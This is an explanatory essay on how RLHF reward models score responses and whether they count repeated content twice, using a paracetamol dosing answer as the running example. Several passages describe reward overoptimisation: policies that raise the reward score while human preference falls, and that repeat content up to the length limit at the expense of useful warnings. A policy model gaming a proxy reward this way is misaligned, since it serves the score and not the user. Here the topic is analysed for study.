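# Additive reward models and the diminishing value of repeated content

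## How reward models score text, and where sums enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score for how good the response is. A language model first learns to predict text, in the longest stage of its training. Developers then use a reward model to shape how it answers people. Human labelers compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model being trained the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reward models as proxy objectives. Training raises the score, which improves the responses only to the extent that the score tracks their quality.

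Because the score covers the whole response, it does not show how much each sentence contributed. In one simple account, each useful statement has a value, and the score behaves like the sum of those values. A statement made twice would then count twice, although repeating it does little for the reader. Some rewards have such a sum in their formula, while others could only come to behave this way through training.

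For example, a user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take for a headache, and the response has three sentences. The first, *d*, gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. The second, *w*, warns that taking more than this can damage the liver. The third, *w′*, rewords that warning, saying that going over the recommended amount puts the liver at risk. The marginal contribution of *w′* is the score of the full response minus the score of the response that stops after *w*.

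### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Training starts from comparisons because, in some domains, people find them easier to give than absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found this when they trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. A widely copied recipe for language models comes from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy, and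 the reward model has to predict the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

The usual formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*<sub>c</sub> the chosen response, *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one and *r* the score. Then

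$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Each training step changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

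This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the data therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores until responses written by their labelers averaged zero. A single score of 3 thus means little by itself. The marginal contribution of *w′* is meaningful because it is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so any constant cancels.

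The loss also applies to whole responses, with no separate terms for sentences, facts or warnings. If the training data held many pairs that differed only by a repeated warning, and labelers chose the shorter response, the loss would push the contribution of *w′* below zero. Without such pairs, the value of a repeat depends on what the network learned from other comparisons.

### From text to one number

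The network itself is nearly always a language model with its last layer replaced. A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. The hidden state at a given position depends on that token and on the ones before it. The last token is thus the only position with access to the entire response. An ordinary language model would use the hidden state there to predict the next token. In a reward model a small "head" turns it into a score, which *CRISP* (2026) writes out as

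$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here **h**<sub>last</sub> is the hidden state at the last real token, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The design has changed little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a linear head on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters for its main experiments, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one on a 72-billion-parameter model. The head can also be nonlinear. *OR Else* uses a small network with one hidden layer on top of a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

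The linear formula contains a sum, since multiplying **w** by **h**<sub>last</sub> means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This sum runs over the entries of the hidden state, not the sentences of the response, and each entry is a complicated, non-linear function of the whole text. The network can represent a score that rises with every warning, or one that rises with the first warning and falls with the next. If a standard reward model adds up values for separate statements, it learned to do so, and only tests on the trained model can establish that it does.

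A reward model might plausibly learn to value repeated content from its training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label records which response won but not why. If many winning responses share a feature such as a high level of detail, the model may give that feature more weight everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant. A repeated liver warning could then score higher because it looks like detail. Training allows this outcome, but that alone does not show that a given reward model values the repeat.

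### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

π is the probability the policy assigns to the response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the model before reinforcement learning, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

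A simpler use is best-of-*N* sampling. The policy generates *N* responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. Developers can also train the policy on the highest-scoring responses, which Lambert discusses as rejection sampling. The same reward model can be used for both training and selection, as the code-scoring model in *CodeScaler* (2026) is. If two sampled answers about paracetamol differ only in that one includes *w′*, best-of-two returns the longer answer whenever the marginal contribution of *w′* is positive, however small.

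Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over many thousands of responses, and small errors in the score can grow into consistent patterns in the policy's output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this by training summarising policies against one reward model with different strengths of optimisation and asking people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human judgment.

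### Other rewards in use

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the policy then defines an implicit reward equal to β times the logarithm of π/π<sub>ref</sub>, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. A language model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. DPO's implicit reward therefore contains a sum over tokens, but the term for each token in *w′* depends on the prefix, which already contains *w*.

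An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to compare two responses or grade one, for example from 1 to 10. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats the judge and the trained scoring network as two ways of approximating the same underlying quality. The grade doesn't involve a sum either. The judge's instructions can address repetition and length. One widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, though the judge may not comply.

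Rubrics break the judgment into a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and tried two ways of turning them into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights of those the response meets. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade, so any adding happens inside the judge. Both methods remain in use. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging the separate scores as the default. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the single grade.

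A program can compute a reward for a long factual answer by splitting it into short claims, checking each one against a reference source and adding up credit for those the source supports. The reward formula then explicitly contains a sum over content, so its designers have to decide how to score duplicate claims.

Process reward models score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem or other reasoning task. The standard training target is whether a step is valid given the problem and all the earlier steps. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum, and a weighted sum that favours later steps as ways to combine the step scores into one score for the solution. Only the mean and the weighted sum add the step scores, so designers decide whether the scoring involves a sum.

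### Three meanings of "additive"

All these sums can earn a reward the name "additive", yet they have different consequences for a repeated warning.

A reward is **additive over content** if it is a sum over statements and each statement has a fixed value whatever else the response contains. If the liver warning *w* has a positive value, and the reward treats the rewording *w′* as another statement of equal value, then *w′* adds as much to the reward as *w* did. Of the three meanings, only this one implies by itself that the reward counts repeated content twice. A count of supported claims fits this meaning exactly, unless the program removes duplicates.

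Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They modelled the preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, where each clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for its time steps. Each reward depended on the current observation and action, or on the last four observations in the video games, so an agent that returned to the same situation and repeated the same action would collect the same amount again. In a footnote, they mention a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations, which could avoid this. Work on learning from preferences still uses sums over clips. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aggregates per-step predictions over a clip before comparing it with another.

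**Additive over steps or tokens.** Here the reward is a sum over positions, but the value at each position may depend on everything before it. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, shows that any reward model's final score can take this form. Read the model's output after each token, and call the change from one token to the next that token's increment. The increments add up to the final score because the intermediate values cancel. Done sentence by sentence for the paracetamol answer, with the prompt left out of the notation, this gives

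$$r(d\,w\,w') = r(d) + \big[r(d\,w) - r(d)\big] + \big[r(d\,w\,w') - r(d\,w)\big]$$

The last bracket is the marginal contribution of *w′*, which can be positive, zero or negative. Every scoring function satisfies this equation, so it implies nothing about repetition.

Standard training uses only a reward model's output at the final token, and Nikulkov found that the outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Halfway through two competing responses, ordinary reward models picked the better one between 48% and 60% of the time. Extra training terms that pushed each intermediate output towards the final score raised this to as much as 88.9%. Increments can also depend heavily on context. In one of Nikulkov's examples, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the retrained model's score drops when a response goes on to an eleventh.

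A reward that is **additive over criteria** is a weighted sum of verdicts on the whole response, covering attributes such as accuracy, safety and clarity. A criterion for warning about liver damage is met once the warning *w* appears, so the repeat *w′* adds no points there. The repeat raises the reward only if it improves another verdict, such as one on thoroughness that rewards sheer quantity. It lowers the reward if the rubric contains a criterion for concision. Learned reward models may also approximate such a sum. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats a weighted sum of quality dimensions as the ideal that a single score should approach, and such a sum is compatible with any treatment of repeats.

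The table applies the formulas to the second liver warning.

| Reward | Sum in the formula | What the formula implies for *w′* |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | None over content | Nothing; depends on training |
| DPO's implicit reward | Over tokens, each given its prefix | Nothing; depends on training |
| LLM judge, with or without a rubric to read | None | Nothing; depends on the judge |
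| Rubric with separate checks | Over criteria | No change unless a verdict changes |
| Count of supported claims | Over claims | One more point unless duplicates are removed |
| Process reward model | Over steps, with a mean or weighted sum | Depends on the step's score and the aggregation |

Where the formula implies nothing, a measurement can still decide the matter. Score four versions of the answer: *d* alone, *d* with *w*, *d* with *w′*, and all three sentences. If the reward is additive over content, the rewording adds the same amount whether or not the first warning is present:

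$$r(d\,w\,w') - r(d\,w) = r(d\,w') - r(d)$$

A smaller left-hand side means that the reward model discounts the warning once the answer already contains it.

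## What a repeated statement is worth

Interpreting the four-version test requires judging how much the second liver warning is worth to the reader. A set function can describe such values by assigning a number to every collection of items. Here the items are the sentences of an answer, so *w* and *w′* are two items even though they make the same point.

### Modular, submodular and coverage functions

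Let *F*(*S*) be the value of a set of sentences *S*. In this notation, the marginal contribution of a sentence *s*, also called its marginal gain, is

$$\Delta(s \mid S) = F(S \cup \{s\}) - F(S)$$

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity to define two kinds of function. A function is **modular** if the gain from each sentence is the same whatever *S* contains. When an empty answer has value 0, a modular function is a plain sum:

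$$F(S) = \sum_{s \in S} F(\{s\})$$

This is the reward that the previous section called additive over content. A function is **submodular** if a sentence never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. For every *A* ⊆ *B* and every sentence *s* outside *B*,

$$\Delta(s \mid A) \ge \Delta(s \mid B)$$

One example of diminishing returns is a drone that surveys gorilla nests. Once it has covered an area, neighbouring areas provide less new information. Submodularity requires only that the gain from adding an item not increase as the set grows. The gain can stay the same, so every modular function is also submodular. A submodular reward can therefore still give full value to repeated content.

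A **coverage function** is more specific. Let *v*<sub>p</sub> be the value of a point *p*, and let *n*<sub>p</sub>(*S*) be the number of sentences in *S* that make it. Then

$$C(S) = \sum_{p} v_p \, \min\big(1,\, n_p(S)\big)$$

The minimum reaches 1 when one sentence makes the point and stays at 1 however many others repeat it. Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025), in *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, use a version in which every point is worth 1. The reward for a route through a network is the number of groups of locations it reaches, so further stops in the same group add nothing.

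Suppose the dose *d* is worth 4 to the user and the liver warning is worth 3 in either wording. The three-sentence answer scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 under the sum and 4 + 3 = 7 under coverage. The last sentence, *w′*, adds 3 under the sum and 0 under coverage. If *w′* also told the user to seek help after an overdose even without symptoms, and that advice were worth 1, coverage would rise to 8. Somebody has to decide which sentences make the same point before applying the coverage formula.

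*Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction* (Ross, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) defines submodularity for lists, which, unlike sets, have an order and can contain the same item twice. The gain from appending an item to a list must be no larger if other items are appended first. In the paper's simplest example, a list's value is 0 until a suitable item appears and 1 from then on, as with a row of advertisements that succeeds if the user clicks any of them. Coverage likewise counts each point in an answer once, however often the answer repeats it.

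### Reading costs and the length limit

Reading takes time, so suppose each sentence costs the user 1. An answer with the dose and *k* warnings has *k* + 1 sentences. For *k* of at least 1, its net value is

$$\text{sum: } 4 + 3k - (k+1) = 3 + 2k \qquad\quad \text{coverage: } 7 - (k+1) = 6 - k$$

Both formulas give 5 for the dose and one warning. Adding a second warning raises the sum to 7 but lowers coverage to 4. A policy that maximises coverage therefore stops after one warning, while one that maximises the sum repeats the warning until it reaches the length limit. With a limit of ten sentences, it would give the dose and nine warnings, for a sum of 21.

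Because the dose is worth more than the warning, the policy can score even higher under the additive reward by stating only the dose, ten times, for a total of 10 × (4 − 1) = 30. The highest-scoring answer then never mentions liver damage, so repetition displaces useful content as well as wasting time.

Raising the cost per sentence doesn't repair the sum. At any cost below 4, ten statements of the dose remain the best answer. At any cost above 4, the best answer is empty. No fixed cost makes *d* followed by *w* the winner. Under coverage, any cost between 0 and 3 does. (A later section covers algorithms that train policies on submodular rewards.)

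### Repetition as evidence

Double counting also misleads a reader who is deciding whether a claim is true. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. Suppose the odds start even and two reports each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second report copies the first, it would follow the first whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio given the first is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

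Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. A reader who reaches 94% from a report and its copy has added log 4 twice, once for each. In the paracetamol answer, both warnings come from one language model, so *w′* adds little or no evidence that an overdose harms the liver.

Many cases fall between a copy and an independent report. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that both relied on one wire-service report would give him more evidence than that, though still less than independent reporting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. When *k* reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together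 they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Two reports are worth 2 when ρ is 0, about 1.33 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1.

People often ignore this dependence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* and trace the experimental evidence for it to Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann. In the paper's model, when an AI recommendation is based partly on facts a person already has, the person may count those facts twice. The recommendation can then make the person's decisions worse, even though it contains useful information.

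Some language models make a similar error. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. With ten copies, acceptance was lower, at 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, which is hard to reconcile with each report adding a fixed amount of belief.

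Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three reprints, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the prompt included a note that the reprints came from one wire story, it accepted none. If the model had only ignored the extra copies, acceptance would have stayed near 64%, so the note seems to have made it discount the original report too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found signs that most of the models it tested are sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources.

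Models can also discount repeated reports too much. Shao and colleagues gave models simulated reports, each correct 65% of the time, and told them to count each source once. That rule is exact when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when reports from one source have independent errors. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 trials, and their probabilities were further from the correct ones as a result. The instruction worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when errors were independent and improved them when the reports were copies.

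Medical reviewers handle the problem by counting studies instead of publications. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to systematic reviews, tells them to link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each.

### When preferences permit a sum

Decision theorists have worked out when a sum can represent preferences over options with several attributes. For an answer, the attributes could be whether it contains *d*, *w* and *w′*. A central condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among any subset of the attributes do not depend on the remaining ones (*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, 2015). *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) shows that if preferences are continuous and at least three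 attributes matter, this condition guarantees a sum that ranks every option correctly.

The two warnings violate this condition. The user wants the answer to include *w* if *w′* is missing, but if *w′* is already there, the user is indifferent to *w* or would rather leave it out to save time, so no fixed value for *w* can produce both preferences.

A reward model needs more than a correct ranking, because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Additive independence is a stronger condition, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa covered it in a 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) states it in terms of gambles. Two gambles must be equally good whenever each attribute has the same probabilities in both, even if the attributes are combined differently. Utility is a sum over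 the attributes exactly when this condition holds.

Their counterexample involves health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. One gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely and has an expected utility of 2. Another gives an even chance of both or neither and has an expected utility of 2.5. Each gamble offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so adding separate utilities for health and wealth would give both gambles the same value.

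For the two warnings the preference runs the other way. Take answers that already contain the dose, and ignore reading time. An even chance of both warnings or neither has an expected value of (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. An even chance of *w* alone or *w′* alone guarantees one warning and is worth 7. The difference comes from an interaction term:

$$F(d,w,w') - F(d,w) - F(d,w') + F(d) = 7 - 7 - 7 + 4 = -3$$

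In a sum, this term must be 0. For health and wealth, it is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. The four-version test measures the same quantity using a reward model's scores instead of the user's values.

Debreu's theorem also has a limitation here because a sentence is either present or absent, and standard theories of additive utility exclude applications with discrete variables, as the computer scientist Christophe Gonzales points out. Preferential independence among statements would therefore not be enough to show that an additive utility function exists. Additive independence avoids this gap because Bacchus and Grove define it for attributes with as few as two values.

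Changing the units can make the value of an answer additive again. If *w* and *w′* interact only with each other, the value is a function of *d* plus a function of the pair. Coverage, similarly, is additive over points but not over sentences.

The choice of units can matter a great deal. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, group retrieved documents by source, delete exact copies within a group and keep passages that add something. Each group then makes one bounded contribution. To test the effect of grouping, they gave four models 160 words from a single source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the answer the text favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points.

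### Substitutes and complements

Whether a second piece of information is redundant also depends on the decision it serves. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals substitutes if, in every decision problem, each becomes less valuable when the other is available, and complements if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the terms for one decision problem at a time. They measure a signal's value by the expected payoff from choosing the best action after seeing it. Signals are substitutes in the basic sense if this value is submodular, meaning that a signal never adds more value when more signals are already known, and complements if it is supermodular.

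They illustrate the extremes with a person who guesses the result of a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, and earns 1 for a correct guess. Guessing blindly earns 0.5 on average. If two signals each reveal the result, the first raises the payoff to 1 and the second adds nothing. Suppose instead that each signal is a random 0 or 1, and the result is 1 exactly when the two differ. Either signal alone leaves the payoff at 0.5, but together they raise it to 1.

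Answers can also contain complements, which are statements worth more together than separately. Telling a user that a cold remedy also contains paracetamol is of limited use without giving the maximum dose. A user who knows both can work out how many tablets are still safe. Coverage functions can't represent this added value because they are all submodular, so they suit repeated warnings better than facts that readers need to combine.

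Chen and Waggoner also looked for signals that are substitutes in every decision problem. Apart from trivial cases such as exact copies, their results were largely negative. Two differently worded warnings might therefore be redundant for someone choosing a dose but not for someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

What the reader already knows matters in the same way. Amin and colleagues write *v*(*H*) for the value of a person's own information *H*, and define the marginal value of an AI signal *A* as

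$$v(A \mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H)$$

They prove that this can be any multiple of the signal's value on its own, from zero upwards. A pharmacist may gain nothing even from the first liver warning, while another user gains its full value of 3.

### Any score as a sum of increments

The previous section split the score of the three-sentence answer into increments. The same split works for a score *r* of any sequence of sentences *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>:

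$$r(s_1 \dots s_n) = r(\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ r(s_1 \dots s_i) - r(s_1 \dots s_{i-1}) \big]$$

where *r*(∅) is the score of an empty answer. Mathematicians call this identity a telescoping sum.

Under coverage, the increments for *d*, *w* and *w′* are 4, 3 and 0. If the rewording, *w′*, comes before the original warning, *w*, then *w′* adds 3 and *w* adds 0, and the total is still 7. Whichever warning comes first gets all the credit, and a later section describes ways to divide it between them.

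Prajapat and colleagues use the identity in training. Their agent receives the marginal gain at each step instead of a single reward at the end, which makes the training signal less noisy. The method works for any set function, including those with strongly diminishing returns.

### Legitimate reasons to repeat

The calculations so far assume that the user takes in every sentence and remembers it, but real readers skim. Suppose a user notices each warning with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The expected value of *k* warnings is then

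$$3\,(1 - 0.4^k)$$

The first warning adds 1.8, the second 0.72 and the third 0.29. If reading each sentence subtracts 0.5, two warnings are better than one and a third is not worth including. If it subtracts 1, the answer should contain only one warning.

This resembles the result for evidence, where each further noisy report from one source adds a positive but smaller amount. Here the noise comes from the user's reading, so even a word-for-word copy can help. A copy helps less if the user's lapses in attention are related. Someone who stops after the first sentence will miss every later warning, so moving the warning to the top would help them more than repeating it.

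A user may forget a warning given forty messages ago, but a coverage function that treats a point as permanently made gives no value to repeating it. One alternative is to multiply the point's original value by the probability that the user has forgotten it. For a warning originally worth 3, if that probability is 0.1 just after the warning, an immediate repeat is worth 0.3. If the probability has risen to 0.7 by the time the user asks about a second dose, a reminder is worth 2.1.

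Repeating a warning can also add information. It may signal that the warning matters more than the other advice, although the signal weakens if every answer repeats every warning. Rewording can help a user who did not understand the first version. When the user mentions a new fact, such as heavy drinking, connecting the liver risk to it makes a new point.

A reward can give credit for some repetition without being a plain sum. Prajapat and colleagues describe a task in which an agent collects items from several groups and earns credit for only a fixed number from each. Under the same rule with a limit of two, an answer could earn credit for stating a critical warning at the start and again at the end, but not for a third mention.

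### Adding and averaging

Human raters may not add up the parts of an answer at all. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people to rate the likeableness of a person described by a list of adjectives. Adding two mildly favourable adjectives to two highly favourable ones lowered the rating, which is what an average predicts. A sum would have gone up. Four highly favourable adjectives did earn a better rating than two, which a plain average can't explain. Anderson accounted for both results with an average that includes an initial impression:

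$$R = \frac{\omega_0 I_0 + \sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\omega_0 + \sum_i \omega_i}$$

Here *I*<sub>0</sub> is the impression before any information arrives, the *s*<sub>i</sub> are the values of the items, and the ω's are weights. Adding more items of the same high value moves the rating from a neutral start toward that value, but never past it.

The table applies the three rules to the paracetamol answer, ignoring the effort of reading. In the last column, the initial impression is 0 and has the same weight as one sentence. The sentence *x* warns about a different risk and is also worth 3, and the padding sentence is worth 0.

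| Answer | Sum | Coverage | Average with initial impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| *d*, *w* | 7 | 7 | 2.33 |
| *d*, *w*, *w′* | 10 | 7 | 2.50 |
| *d*, *w*, *x* | 10 | 10 | 2.50 |
| *d*, *w*, padding | 7 | 7 | 1.75 |

Padding lowers the score only under averaging. Raters who average would mark padding down even if it took no time to read, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to do the same. These raters would not necessarily mark down repetition, since *w′* still raises the score slightly. A plain average, with no initial impression, gives 4 to the dose alone and 3.5 to the dose with its warning, so it penalises a useful sentence for being less valuable than the one before. Anderson's participants judged people, not written answers, so labelers who compare chatbot responses may combine information differently.

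Averaging also complicates the four-version test. In the last column, *w′* adds 0.33 to an answer with only the dose but 0.17 to an answer that already has *w*. The test would show a discount even though the formula doesn't depend on whether two sentences make the same point. A fifth version of the answer, with *x* in place of *w′*, would distinguish averaging from coverage. Under averaging *x* also adds 0.17, whereas under coverage it adds 3 and the repeat adds nothing.

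## What learned reward models do with features and with repeated text

Researchers have rarely scored the four versions of an answer directly. They have more often studied which features of a response raise its score, and a few have given reward models the same text several times.

### How the last layer combines features

One can rewrite the sum inside a linear head as a sum over features. Suppose a feature of the text, such as the presence of a safety warning, corresponds to a direction **p** in the hidden state, and let *a* = **p**<sup>⊤</sup>**h**<sub>last</sub> be the strength of that feature for a given response. If a set of such directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, describes the whole hidden state, the score becomes

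$$r(x,y) = b + \sum_k a_k(x,y)\,\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}_k\big)$$

Each feature adds its strength times a fixed weight. However, the strength of one feature can depend on several sentences at once.

Suppose one feature adds 3 points for each warning in the paracetamol answer, and a second subtracts 3 points when a sentence restates an earlier one. If the dose is worth 4 points, the answer with both warnings scores 4 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 7, the same as under coverage. Without the second feature, it scores 10. A reward that is additive over features can therefore still give no points for a repeat, if the model has learned a feature for repetition.

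Some reward model features depend on earlier text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used one on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters and found a feature for the phrase "No problem" that activates only after an earlier "Thank you". Adding both phrases to the statement that Paris is France's capital raised its score considerably, although they add no information. A sum with a fixed value for each phrase could not reproduce the feature's dependence on the earlier "Thank you".

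### Regressions on labelled features

One way to find out what a reward model values is to label many responses and see which labels go with high scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains 160,800 pairs of responses that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 yes-or-no features, and the researchers fitted the equation

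$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here *t*(τ) is 1 if text *t* has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The term α<sub>i</sub> accounts for the effect of the prompt, ε is the error, and β<sub>τ</sub> is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

They fitted the equation to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, both based on DeBERTa, a language model with 435 million parameters. Only one had hh-rlhf in its training data. Other features being equal, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones in the model trained without hh-rlhf, but 2.09 points higher in the model trained with it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence was 1.40 in the model without hh-rlhf and 0.81 in the other. Preference training had changed what the score depended on, largely as intended.

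The equation assumes that features add and has no terms for combinations of them, so its coefficients can't show whether the assumption is true. The labels describe the whole text, so an answer with one liver warning and an answer with nine could receive identical labels.

Separate labels for *w* and *w′* would not be enough either. Under coverage, the four versions of the paracetamol answer are worth 4 with no warning and 7 with one or both. The best-fitting sum starts at 4.75 and adds 1.5 for each warning, although the first warning adds 3 and the second adds nothing.

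The errors of this fit show the interaction that the sum leaves out. The sum is 0.75 too high for the answers with no warning and with both, and 0.75 too low for the two answers with one. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such errors to test for additivity in reward functions inferred from observed behaviour. The method varies two features, holds the rest at their median values, and fits a separate effect for each of the two. Any pattern left in the errors is an interaction. With two warnings that are each either present or absent, this is the same as the four-version test, and each error is a quarter the size of the interaction term, −3.

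### Nineteen scores in one sum

Some reward models explicitly add up scores for named qualities. ArmoRM, an open model based on Llama 3 8B, has 19 linear heads with labels such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. A small network sets each head's weight from the prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum. Because the weights don't depend on the response, the score is additive over criteria for any one prompt. The formula doesn't determine how a second warning in the response changes the safety score.

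The 19 scores overlap heavily. Across 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, the helpfulness and correctness heads have a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The safety head has correlations between 0.83 and 0.86 with the heads for honesty, harmlessness and truthfulness. A response that gains on safety tends to gain on the other three, so the sum can count one underlying quality four times. This can happen without any repeated text, because a single warning can raise all four scores. The network that sets the weights may compensate by weighting the overlapping heads less.

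The overlap seems to arise mostly before the last layer. The heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and their similarity accounts for only 28% of the variation in the correlations. The heads probably rise together because their shared hidden state does not separate the qualities cleanly, but confirming this would require an experiment that alters the hidden state.

ArmoRM's verbosity head detects wordiness. In 200 pairs of answers that human raters had scored very differently for verbosity but similarly for other qualities, the head gave the wordier answer the higher score 95% of the time. The hidden state therefore contains the information needed to discount some padding, and the weight on the verbosity head determines how the final score uses it.

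### Biases that lie along one direction

If an unwanted feature has its own direction in the last hidden state, developers can delete that direction without retraining the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models: three from Skywork's second series (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa.

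They began with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a direct answer and the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. The average hidden state on one side minus the average on the other gives a direction **p**, which they scale to length 1. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

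With a linear head, this changes the score by −(**p**<sup>⊤</sup>**h**)(**w**<sup>⊤</sup>**p**), which is exactly the contribution of that feature in the sum above.

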